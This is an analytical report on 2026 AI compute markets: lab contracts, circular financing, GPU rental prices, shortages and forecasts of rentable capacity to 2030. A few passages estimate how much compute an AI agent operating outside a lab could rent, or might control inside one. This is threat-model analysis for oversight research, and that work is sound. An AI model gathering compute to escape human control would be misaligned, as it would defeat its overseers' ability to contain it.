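Long contracts are attractive partly because short-term compute is so expensive. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on short-term compute, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. The difference can be large. Google pays SpaceX $11 billion a year to lease 110,000 chips, which would need about 230 MW if they are Blackwells. At that power, the price is $48 billion per gigawatt per year, nearly four times that of Anthropic's contract in Norway. A company that can't sign a six-year contract may therefore get far less compute for the same money.

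OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 also gives a rough idea of its growth. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the price used earlier to check its 2025 fleet, $50 billion would rent an average of 3.4 million H100e over the year. If the fleet grew from 1.74 million at a constant percentage rate, it would reach about 5.7 million by December, or 3.3 times its starting size. If OpenAI paid 30% more per hour because of the tight market, its fleet would only roughly double, to about 3.7 million.

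In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to increase their computing power about fourfold in 2026, partly because other analysts thought each would have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. OpenAI could grow that much within the $50 billion budget if it paid about $1.50 per H100e-hour. That price is plausible because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but it would leave little room for expensive short-term rentals.

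### Counting the same chips twice

A chip supplier, a cloud company and a landlord can each announce a deal for the same machines. OpenAI's three chip agreements total 26 GW, and its Ohio campus and Stargate sites total nearly 20 GW of whole-site power. Many of the chips would go into those sites, so adding the two totals would count them twice. The 457 MW of AMD chips in OpenAI's TensorWave contract may also count toward OpenAI's 6 GW agreement with AMD.

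In one arrangement described by Cape Fear Advisors, a financing company bought Google TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which Broadcom guarantees. The details are spread across four other companies' filings, so someone adding up chip sales, debts, equipment leases and data center leases could count each chip four times.

Even the totals for a single company can be misleading. Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures in Anthropic's filing overlap and cannot be added together. In October, Forlini reported a total of up to $567 billion, which included the additional TPUs for 2028 to 2031. The $895.4 billion in the November filing excludes those TPUs but is much higher because it covers more of Anthropic's other contracts.

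Adding up announcements can also miss deals. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's filing with those of its suppliers, investors and landlords and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. For example, Anthropic does not name Akamai, a cloud company to which it has committed about $11.6 billion.

The safest approach is to count capacity only once, at the buildings, because every chip needs a building with power and cooling, and outsiders can check whether the building exists. Chip agreements are useful for predicting what the buildings will contain, and dollar commitments for judging whether the lab will pay.

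### Suppliers that finance their customers

Many of the companies that sell compute to the labs also give them money to buy it, which critics call circular financing. Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI, for example, equals 60% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, and much of that budget pays for Nvidia chips, usually through a cloud company. When a supplier funds its customer, a large order may reflect the supplier's willingness to take risks more than demand for AI. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and future sales to that customer.

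Anthropic has similar arrangements with three suppliers. Google can provide up to $20 billion more and Amazon up to $15 billion, on top of the $15 billion of shares they bought in 2026. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for its equipment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't take the Broadcom financing in cash, and that the 9% annual interest is added to the debt. If Anthropic put off a payment for five years, it would owe about 56% more.

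For Anthropic, though, the three offers are small compared with its orders. They total $77 billion, about 17% of what it expects to incur by the end of 2030. It also had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, much of it from recent share sales.

The main reply to the critics is that customers now pay for much of the compute. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. It spent $1.60 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in 2025, but 58 cents in the third quarter of 2026. Its own sales could therefore cover most of its payments to suppliers.

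That revenue is much less secure than the bills. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic still has to pay for its capacity. Revenue growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Blodget (2026) argues in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that revenue barely grew between July and September. But he worked out the monthly figures from quarterly totals and news reports, so this claim is much less well established than the quarterly slowdown.

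Anthropic needs to keep growing to meet its compute commitments, but much more slowly than it has recently. If it keeps spending 58% of its revenue on compute, commitments of $116 billion a year would require annual revenue of about $200 billion, roughly three times the third-quarter rate. Another three quarters of 47% growth would be enough, and the company has until at least the end of 2027 to reach that level. Without growth, the $69.8 billion due in the next 12 months would slightly exceed its revenue, and it would have to start using its cash.

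The argument from revenue is therefore fairly strong for the contracts Anthropic has already signed, but weaker for those it would need to keep quadrupling its compute every year. OpenAI is harder to judge because less is known about its recent revenue and it relies on a much larger guarantee from a single supplier.

If a lab's revenue fell short, it might still keep its chips. A lab that has to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it has little reason to leave the chips idle, and could move them from serving customers to research. An AI agent inside the lab might then have more compute, even as the lab's business shrank. Outsiders would be more likely to get the capacity if the lab stopped paying altogether or canceled contracts that allow it to leave early.

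## What an outsider could rent in 2026

The labs' supply contracts cost billions of dollars and cover capacity that takes years to deliver, so few other companies could sign one. Most outsiders rent what the labs and other large customers don't take, and for part of 2026 that was almost nothing. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a search around March for just 64 H100s or H200s. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked were sold out, and most had no chips of either kind coming off contract.

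### Who rents to outsiders, and how many chips

An outsider can rent from a hyperscaler such as Amazon, from a neocloud, or through a marketplace such as Vast.ai, where many owners list their machines. Buyers and sellers negotiate large rentals privately, so the largest cluster a new customer can get depends on what is available and how long the customer will commit.

Labs get the largest blocks. Their four- and five-year contracts with neoclouds are typically for 50 MW, 100 MW or more, according to SemiAnalysis. 50 to 100 MW powers about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwells, or 60,000 to 120,000 H100e. A well-funded outsider can get fairly close to the bottom of that range. Reflection AI, for example, rents an estimated 45,000 H100e from SpaceX. Perhaps the largest block on offer to new customers in late 2026 was the 50,000 H200s at Colossus 1, which nobody else can use until early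 2027.

Most large neoclouds prefer to rent for at least a year, and some no longer rent out single servers, which usually hold eight GPUs. Customers who want only a few chips can use companies such as RunPod and Lambda, which specialize in shorter rentals, or marketplaces, which accept very small orders.

Marketplaces can't supply much, though. On November 14, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collects listings from RunPod and Vast.ai, showed between 2 and 15 offers for each of several types of chip with at least 80 GB of memory. If each offer were a full eight-chip server, 15 offers would total 120 chips. Most of these types were workstation chips, so there may have been more offers for the H100. But a buyer who rented from many owners would have chips in many buildings, and the links between them would be too slow for training one large model. Prices in such a small market are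 also erratic. The lowest price for one version of the A100 had doubled in a week.

### The shortage at the start of the year

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwells arrived, because a Blackwell does the same work for less money.

Those prices come from a monthly SemiAnalysis survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Each is the midpoint of a range that covers the middle half of the market. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the ranges as $1.45 to $1.95 in October and $2.00 to $2.70 in March, so some customers paid less in March than others had paid in October. The March midpoint was the same as in the second quarter of 2024, when the H100 was much closer to being Nvidia's best chip. The prices assume that the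 customer pays a quarter of the contract in advance, which many small buyers can't do.

On-demand prices, which customers pay by the hour without a commitment, did not rise ahead of the shortage. An on-demand H100 cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in both October and January. By February none were left to rent, and SemiAnalysis still listed them as sold out in April. Providers set a fixed on-demand price and seldom change it, so the chips can run out before the price changes. Customers who already had on-demand chips kept them, even when providers raised prices.

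By the time SemiAnalysis published its article, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, so waiting for new chips did not help much either.

Buyers who would pay enough could rent some chips. On Amazon's cloud, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s, a type of Blackwell chip, as "spot" capacity, which Amazon can take back at short notice. Some tenants split up their clusters and sublet the parts.

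SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to demand for coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and for generated images and video. Supply was also slow to respond. Memory prices rose sharply, and server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters. Lenders probably held back other clusters, because according to SemiAnalysis they still rely heavily on guarantees from hyperscalers.

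The labs made the shortage worse for outsiders by renewing their leases on older H100s and H200s, so those chips never came back on the market. They also began signing contracts of less than four years, the kind smaller AI companies usually depend on.

### Prices from spring to December

Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing power, publishes a price index. ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, has described the index in an announcement as based on transactions. The Ornn prices in the table come from the investor Tunguz for the spring, FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) for June and 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) for September. The last two rows are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). All prices are per chip-hour. The two spring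 prices for the H200 are calculated from the gap between H200 and B200 prices.

| Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | | $2.03 | $2.31 | Ornn index |
| Late April | | $3.15 | $4.95 | Ornn index |
| Mid-June | | $3.47–3.78 | | Ornn index |
| September 7 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | Ornn index |
| October 16 | $2.74 | | | Completed neocloud rentals |
| November 28 | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | Implied prices |

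The H200 and B200 clearly became more expensive over the year, but the March prices make the increase look larger than it was. A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so it is unlikely to have generally rented for less than the $2.35 customers were paying for an H100. SemiAnalysis also found B200s nearly impossible to rent that month. Ornn's March price may have reflected a few unusual rentals.

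Silicon Data, another company that tracks rents, found a much smaller increase. Its spot price for the B200 was 28% higher in November than in May, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Prices for one-year contracts had risen 22% and those for two-year contracts 14%. The smaller increases for longer contracts suggest that buyers and sellers expected the shortage to ease.

The H100's price moved less steadily. It rose 22% on Ornn's index in the month to September 7, swinging between the mid-$2 range and more than $3. Both later readings were lower.

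By late November, there were signs that chips were becoming easier to find. Parekh reports that Ornn's price for the B300, a newer Blackwell, had fallen 24% since mid-October. Prices for the H200 had fallen 16% and for the B200 about 9% since early November, and SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers and others in the trade gave the outlet the impression that some AI developers had rented more servers than they needed.

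However, prices had not fallen far. In the week to November 28, the implied price of an H200 rose 14.7% and that of a B200 rose 4.7%, while the B300 fell another 5.7%. The B200 still cost about 40% more than in early September. At the start of December, an outsider probably had more choice than in March, but would have paid more for most chips.

Outsiders who only needed a model's output did better. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of AI tokens, the units of text that models process, fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose. Phillips attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. But cheap tokens don't help anyone who wants to train a model or run a private one.

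### Why the price measures disagree

In mid-October, the median advertised on-demand price for renting an H100 was $3.53 an hour, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. That was 29% higher than the $2.74 an hour shown by an index of completed neocloud rentals. EconoTimes warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since they use different data and cover different periods.

Much of the gap could come from how the two measures weight large rentals. The index of completed rentals gives them more weight, whereas a median of listings counts every provider equally, regardless of size. Suppose one large provider rents out 800 H100s at $2.55, and four small providers rent out 50 each at $3.50. The average price per chip is $2.74, but the median provider charges $3.50.

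Listings also show asking prices, which may be higher than what customers pay. Sometimes a provider has no chips available at the advertised price. CF Benchmarks, which designs price indices, is building an H100 index from on-demand prices that providers and marketplaces publish, so the index will probably have some of the same problems.

The way a price index is weighted can hide a shortage. SemiAnalysis's composite H100 index combines listings with its contract survey and gives hyperscalers extra weight. It stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, while the one-year contract price rose 38%.

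An implied price, like the $11.46 for a Blackwell, is calculated from other information, in this case Google's fee to SpaceX. EconoTimes does not explain how it calculated its implied prices for November 28, so they are best treated as approximate. The H200 figure looks especially odd because an H200 cost 39% more than an H100 in September but 133% more in late November, although the two chips have the same peak speed. The H200 has more memory, which is valuable for running large models, but the figure may also be based on only a few deals.

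On December 1, S&P Global launched 16 daily prices for renting four types of Nvidia chip, as 吳 reports in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (2026). On-demand rentals and rentals that the provider can interrupt have separate prices. S&P quotes each price both per chip-hour and per million tokens of output. If cloud companies and traders adopt these prices, they may provide a better reference, because separating the two kinds of rental should remove one source of confusion.

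The most useful price measure depends on the buyer. A small company that needs a few chips this week will probably pay about the listed price. An AI agent acting outside a lab probably would too, since it couldn't count on getting a bulk discount or having months to negotiate. Contract prices are more relevant to a startup that wants thousands of chips for a year.

### How many chips are free at short notice

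Fleet sizes and availability reports put only loose limits on the number of free chips. At the end of 2025, the cloud capacity available to customers other than the five labs was at most a little over 8 million H100e. A new customer could have chosen from about 80,000 H100e if 1% of that capacity had been vacant, or about 400,000 if 5% had been.

Both percentages are guesses, but 5% seems generous for a year in which on-demand chips were sold out for at least three months. The fleet has also grown since then. If it doubled in 2026, a 5% vacancy rate would now leave about 800,000 H100e free, which is a reasonable upper limit.

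Individual providers have far less. If CoreWeave's 850 MW was IT power, it could support about 590,000 H100e with H100s or a little over 1 million with Blackwells. One percent of that fleet would be about 6,000 to 10,000 H100e.

The October listings suggest a much lower figure for the market as a whole. The 34 providers advertising on-demand H100s would have about 2,200 available in total if each had 64, and 34,000 if each had 1,000. These totals exclude other types of chip and any provider that does not advertise.

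In the spring, probably almost no chips were free at short notice at ordinary prices. By late November, tens of thousands of H100e probably were, and perhaps a few hundred thousand. Even 800,000 H100e would be only 14% to 22% of OpenAI's fleet, which had probably grown to between 3.7 and 5.7 million by December. No single buyer could rent all the free chips quickly, because they were scattered among many providers.

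A buyer who offered twice the market rate could rent more chips than are vacant, because more tenants would sublet their clusters. Most of the extra chips would come from other outsiders.

### What $100 million rents

Renting one H100 at $2.35 an hour costs $20,586 a year, so $100 million rents about 4,900 of them for a year. Matching OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 (1.74 million H100e) for a year would cost about $36 billion. The table shows the same calculation at other prices, counting each B200 as 2.53 H100e.

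| Price used | Per H100e-hour | What $100 million rents for a year | Yearly cost of 1.74 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 6,700 H100e | $26 billion |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 4,900 H100e | $36 billion |
| H100, median listing, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | 3,200 H100e | $54 billion |
| H100, implied price, November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | 3,900 H100e | $45 billion |
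| B200, implied price, November 28, 2026 | $3.76 | 3,000 H100e | $57 billion |

At the latest H100 price, $100 million rents about a fifth less compute than it did in March. Newer chips would not have helped, because in late November B200s cost more than H100s per unit of peak computing power. Buyers may accept the higher price because B200s have more memory and the same job needs fewer of them.

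A smaller buyer can still afford a useful amount of compute. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, $1 million rents 64 H100s for about seven months, if a provider has 64 available.

The gap between OpenAI and an outsider with $100 million to spend has changed much more than the rental price. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 260 times as much computing power as $100 million would rent at October's contract price. By December 2026 it probably had 1,000 to 1,500 times as much as $100 million would rent at the latest H100 price. Part of the increase comes from comparing a one-year contract price with an implied price, but even if one-year contracts still cost $2.35, the multiple would be about 760 to 1,170. For an outsider whose budget did not grow, the gap at least roughly tripled in little more than a year, mainly because OpenAI's fleet grew quickly.

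The $45 billion cost of matching OpenAI's old fleet is a minimum, because the 1.74 million H100e required is more than twice the upper limit for free capacity. The buyer would have to outbid customers who are already using the chips, which would push the price well above $2.95.

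## Forecasts of the rental market, and what they count

Market research firms' forecasts of spending on rented AI chips in 2030 range from $27 billion to $267 billion. These forecasts measure revenue rather than chips, and much of that revenue comes from the frontier labs. Even the higher forecasts therefore don't necessarily mean that other customers will be able to rent far more computing power than they can today.

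### The published figures

The lowest forecast, from MarketsandMarkets' *GPU as a Service Market Size, Share, Growth & Trends*, is a worldwide market of $26.6 billion in 2030. Analysys Mason's *GPUaaS revenue will reach USD130 billion by 2030* (2025) gives $134 billion for the same year. Attwood's *GPU as a service (GPUaaS)* (2026) extends Analysys Mason's forecast to 2032 and puts spending that year at around $844 billion.

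Other firms forecast the revenue of neoclouds alone. ABI Research's *The State of Neocloud* (2025) forecasts that they will earn $250 billion from GPU rental in 2030, whereas an earlier ABI forecast was $65 billion. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* (2025) forecasts almost $180 billion for 2030, and Synergy's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) raises that forecast and extends it to 2031.

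In June 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that the "AI cloud" market would reach $267 billion by 2030, with a fifth going to neoclouds. Its August forecast (Gartner, 2026) covers only rented infrastructure built for AI and ends in 2027.

| Forecaster | Published | End year | Revenue in end year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarketsandMarkets | Undated, 2024 base year | 2030 | $27 billion | GPU rental, including gaming and rendering |
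| ABI Research, earlier forecast | Before December 2025 | 2030 | $65 billion | GPU rental by neoclouds |
| Analysys Mason | October 2025 | 2030 | $134 billion | GPU rental by hyperscalers, neoclouds and telecoms operators |
| Synergy Research Group | October 2025 | 2030 | $180 billion | All neocloud revenue, including OpenAI's chatbot subscriptions |
| ABI Research | December 2025 | 2030 | $250 billion | GPU rental by neoclouds |
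| Synergy Research Group | April 2026 | 2031 | $400 billion | Neocloud revenue |
| Gartner | June 2026 | 2030 | $267 billion | AI cloud, with $53 billion for neoclouds |
| Gartner | August 2026 | 2027 | $66 billion | Rented infrastructure built for AI |
| Attwood, for Analysys Mason | November 2026 | 2032 | $844 billion | GPU rental by all providers, if the labs' spending follows their commitments |

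The MarketsandMarkets forecast is too low under any sensible definition of the market. It includes gaming and rendering, so it should be higher than the others, but its total for 2025, $8.2 billion, is half of what OpenAI alone spent on cloud computing that year. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), CoreWeave expects revenue of $13.0 to $13.3 billion in 2026, which is half of the MarketsandMarkets figure for the whole world in 2030. The forecast's web page also has a heading about the "global aerospace materials market", which is another reason to doubt the forecast.

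### Who counts as a seller

The forecasts for neoclouds differ about as much as those for the whole market. Analysys Mason expected hyperscalers' share of GPU rental to fall from 76% in 2024 to 63% in 2030, which leaves about $50 billion for everyone else, close to Gartner's $53 billion for neoclouds. ABI's figure is five times as high, and so is Synergy's newer one, which works out to about $250 billion for 2030 at its growth rate of 58% a year.

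Synergy's totals are high partly because it treats a lab as a seller of compute. Its 2025 announcement called OpenAI the largest neocloud and counted ChatGPT subscriptions as revenue. Suppose OpenAI pays CoreWeave $1 million to rent chips and sells $2 million of subscriptions that run on them. Adding the two companies' revenue gives $3 million, but only $1 million is rent, and no one else can rent those chips.

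The 2026 edition describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "a distinct but increasingly important category", which could mean that Synergy no longer counts them as neoclouds. It probably still counts at least OpenAI, the largest company in the group. In October 2025 Synergy expected neoclouds to earn more than $23 billion that year, and it later put the total at more than $25 billion. The total should have fallen sharply if Synergy had dropped OpenAI. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion* (2026) also lists both labs among the fastest-growing cloud providers.

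ABI Research's *GPUaaS Revenue for Neocloud Providers* forecasts that neoclouds' revenue from renting out GPUs will grow by 43% a year from what appears to be $42 billion in 2025 (the page omits the word "billion"). That starting point looks too high. CoreWeave, the neocloud that Synergy considers the strongest rival to the hyperscalers, had revenue of $5.1 billion that year, according to its annual report (CoreWeave (2026)), so the other neoclouds together would have needed to earn about seven times as much to bring the total to $42 billion.

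ABI's revenue forecast also fits badly with its capacity forecast. Gergs (2026), in *Neoclouds Will Need to Partner with ISVs to Propel Enterprise AI Adoption*, gives 832 MW of AI capacity across all types of cloud company in 2025 and 30,973 MW in 2035. If capacity grew at a constant rate, it would be about 5.1 GW in 2030. Even if neoclouds owned all of it, they would have to earn $49 billion per gigawatt to reach $250 billion in revenue. That is about what Google pays SpaceX per gigawatt for short-term capacity, and far more than a long contract costs.

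The capacity figures are probably the worse of the two. CoreWeave alone had 850 MW running in early 2026, and 杨 reports in *CoreWeave大涨！Q2营收翻倍超预期，积压订单达1040亿美元* that it reached 1.5 GW by mid-year. The forecasting firm's count for the whole industry is about the size of this one company, so the firm has not measured the market well enough to forecast it five years ahead.

The low neocloud forecasts are doubtful too. By the fall of 2026, CoreWeave had signed contracts for about $132.5 billion of future revenue. Spread evenly over five years, that would be $26.5 billion a year, half of Gartner's forecast for all neoclouds in 2030, without counting any new CoreWeave contracts. Gartner may leave out much of what neoclouds sell to hyperscalers and labs.

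### The labs as customers

In Analysys Mason's latest forecast, Attwood expects the market to reach $844 billion only if OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute grows roughly in line with their announced commitments. The summary of the previous edition, *GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS)*, instead attributed growth to "enterprise spending on GPUaaS infrastructure".

The labs were already a large part of the market in 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year and Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion. Together that equals 44% of the $21 billion that Analysys Mason gives for all GPU rental that year. The labs' true share is probably a little lower, since a cloud bill also includes storage and other services.

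Gartner's narrower forecast must leave out much of the labs' spending. Its total for 2025 is $21.5 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent $23.1 billion on cloud computing. For 2026 Gartner expects $42.3 billion, less than OpenAI's compute budget. Gartner's figures are therefore a poor measure of total cloud capacity, but they may be usable for non-lab capacity.

CoreWeave's accounts show how concentrated the rental business is. In 2024, Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue and one other customer provided 15%, according to the company's stock market filing (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft was renting computing power to OpenAI at the time, so some of the chips it rented from CoreWeave may have served a frontier lab.

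The concentration has since fallen. The table uses figures from CoreWeave's quarterly filings, which Sean (2026) collected in *Customer Concentration, Explained*. CoreWeave identifies these customers only by letter, and the same letter can refer to different customers in different filings.

| Quarter | Revenue | Customers with at least 10% each | Revenue from all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.37 billion | One, with 67% | $0.45 billion |
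| April–June 2026 | $2.58 billion | Three, with 36%, 26% and 10% | $0.72 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $3.66 billion | Two, with 30% and 24% | $1.68 billion |

CoreWeave's two largest customers in the latest quarter are probably hyperscalers or frontier labs. A company filing quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents* names OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta as significant customers, and says that OpenAI committed in March 2025 to pay up to $11.9 billion through October 2030. If the two largest customers are hyperscalers or frontier labs, more than half of CoreWeave's revenue still comes from companies that already have enormous amounts of compute.

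However, smaller customers' payments nearly quadrupled in a year, while CoreWeave's total revenue grew 2.7-fold. This is the best evidence that neoclouds are becoming more useful to outsiders, but part of the increase came from one customer that fell below the 10% line between June and September, which moved its payments into the last column. A customer just under that line could have paid up to $366 million in the latest quarter, so the group could include another frontier lab. About 90% of the year's $2.3 billion revenue growth came from existing customers, and only about $230 million came from new ones.

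CoreWeave's future revenue has also become less concentrated. Alpha Spread reports that the largest customer's share of its signed contracts fell from 85% to 35% during 2025. But chips contracted to a smaller customer are still unavailable to everyone else. About 98% of CoreWeave's revenue comes from customers who committed in advance. In August 2026 its chief executive, Michael Intrator, described its capacity as "sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

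Like CoreWeave, the large neocloud Nebius depends heavily on its biggest customer, which provides 33% of its revenue. ABI also says that most demand for neoclouds comes from chip makers and hyperscalers. It warns that neoclouds could remain suppliers to larger cloud companies if they fail to attract ordinary businesses.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts have mostly been too low so far. As late as October 2025, Gartner (2025) expected spending on AI infrastructure to total $18.3 billion that year, about 15% less than the figure it later published. Synergy's forecast for 2025 was closer, at more than $23 billion against a final total of more than $25 billion.

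The long-range forecasts have changed much more. ABI nearly quadrupled its figure for 2030, and Synergy's newer forecast is about 40% above its old one. Analysys Mason's two forecasts have different end years, but they can't both be right unless the market grows 2.5-fold in 2031 and again in 2032. Its first edition forecast average growth of only 36% a year, so Analysys Mason must have greatly raised its forecast for the years to 2030.

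Part of the error came from prices. In its October 2025 article, Analysys Mason listed falling GPU rents among the threats to neoclouds, but rents rose sharply over the next five months. Gartner has raised its forecast for 2026 by 13%, from $37.5 billion to $42.3 billion, and higher rents could account for the whole increase, with no additional chips.

The firms that publish these forecasts sell them mostly to companies that want the market to be large. Attwood's report costs $8,799 and includes recommendations for companies that rent out GPUs and for their suppliers. ABI Research's *Neocloud Data Centers Market Data Overview* (2026) lists data center developers, equipment makers and investors among its intended readers. A developer seeking a loan, for example, could use a forecast of steep growth to support its application.

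The incentive to exaggerate is a reason for caution, but the record doesn't show a habit of it, since forecasters with the same incentive published figures that were too low in 2025. The incentive may be more of a problem now, because the newest forecasts rely on the labs' announced plans. OpenAI will probably miss its own capacity target for 2027, and forecasts that accept such plans without adjustment will be too optimistic as well.

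The more practical difficulty is that Analysys Mason's free summary leaves out the spending breakdown needed to estimate purchasable compute. Attwood's report divides spending among OpenAI and Anthropic, other AI labs, hyperscalers, and ordinary businesses and others. Without those figures, the split has to be estimated from the labs' side.

### What is left in 2030 without the labs

Attwood's public figure is $844 billion in 2032. If the market grows 40% a year in 2031 and 2032, that means about $430 billion in 2030. Growth of 30% a year would give $500 billion, and growth of 50% would give $375 billion.

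Anthropic's existing commitments average about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. If OpenAI's $50 billion budget for 2026 grew by a third every year, it would reach about $158 billion in 2030. Together the two labs would spend roughly $270 billion that year, or 63% of the market, leaving about $160 billion for everyone else.

OpenAI's share could easily be larger. Its target of 30 GW by 2030 would cost $375 billion a year at the price of Anthropic's Norwegian contract, which is most of the $430 billion forecast. Either Attwood expects OpenAI to fall well short of that target, or the market in 2030 will be larger than forecast.

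Other errors partly offset each other. Some of Anthropic's commitments are leases on equipment and buildings, which Analysys Mason may not count as GPU rental, so subtracting all of them could make the remainder too low. But Google and Meta also rent chips, and Microsoft rents chips to rent out again. Leaving these rentals in makes the remainder too high.

Turning the remainder into H100e requires a price for 2030. Three prices cover a reasonable range:

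- At $1.70 per H100e-hour, rents would be the same as for a one-year H100 contract in October 2025. This would require a severe shortage, since newer chips do much more work per dollar.
- At $0.50, outsiders would pay about what a lab might pay under a long contract. Anthropic's Norwegian price of $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year works out to $0.49 if a gigawatt runs 2.9 million H100e, as Epoch AI projects for OpenAI's New Mexico campus.
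- At $0.85, half the 2025 price, outsiders would pay considerably more than the labs, because they have older chips and shorter contracts.

CoreWeave's revenue suggests that $0.85 is not too low. In the second quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $2.58 billion with an average of about 1.25 GW running, or $8.2 billion per gigawatt per year. If its chips resemble OpenAI's at the end of 2025, this revenue equals $1.00 to $1.45 per H100e-hour, depending on whether CoreWeave reports IT power or whole-site power.

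The table converts the remainder into millions of H100e at each price, assuming a total market of $430 billion. The figures are averages over the year.

| Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic | Left for others | At $1.70 | At $0.85 | At $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $230 billion | 15 | 31 | 53 |
| $270 billion | $160 billion | 11 | 21 | 37 |
| $350 billion | $80 billion | 5 | 11 | 18 |

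The central estimate is about 21 million H100e for all customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. The rows show different guesses about how much of the forecast is already lab spending, but not what would happen if the labs cut back. A cutback would shrink the total as well, and other customers would gain only if cloud companies had already built the capacity and had to rent it to someone else.

Two other forecasts give a rough check on the $160 billion. Analysys Mason's first edition, which emphasized businesses, forecast $134 billion for 2030. Gartner's forecast of $267 billion is higher, but it is close to what Gartner's narrower forecast would reach if growth continued at the 2027 rate, so it too may leave out much of the labs' spending. At $0.85 per H100e-hour, $134 billion would rent 18 million H100e for a year, and $267 billion would rent 36 million.

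Gartner's totals for 2025 and 2026 also imply a starting point, with customers spending about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would rent 2 million H100e, well under the earlier upper limit of about 8 million, which included chips that were not for rent. If Gartner's total excludes most lab spending, all outside customers together were renting only slightly more compute than OpenAI had.

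Outsiders' rented compute would grow from 2 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 21 million in mid-2030, about tenfold, or roughly 70% a year. At $0.50 per H100e-hour it would grow about 90% a year, and at $1.70 about 45%. All three rates are well below the labs' recent growth of three- to fivefold a year. The same $160 billion buys more than three times as much compute at the lowest price as at the highest, so outsiders' share depends heavily on whether chips and power are still scarce in 2030.

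## Limits on growth, and whom they hit first

A lack of chips, electricity, permission to build, or money could slow the growth of both lab compute and the rental market. Shortages of chips and money hit small cloud companies and their customers first. Power and permits are a bigger problem for the labs, which want gigawatts at a single site.

### Chips

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023, when sales of Nvidia's H100 took off, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not reported any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

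Chip makers need fast memory as well as processors, and packaging to join the two. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook lists memory and packaging among the shortages holding back data centers, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Some suppliers have still expanded quickly. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Much of that output goes to Google and Anthropic, so it does little to help small clouds.

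At this rate of growth, the labs can't keep quadrupling their compute without taking most of the world's new chips. The five largest had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025 and would need another 18 million to quadruple that in 2026. If quarterly sales grew steadily from 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and installation took one quarter, about 23 million H100e would come into use worldwide during 2026. The labs would need almost 80% of them, up from about 44% in 2025. Everyone else would get about 5 million, slightly fewer than in 2025. If the labs only tripled their compute, everyone else would get about 11 million.

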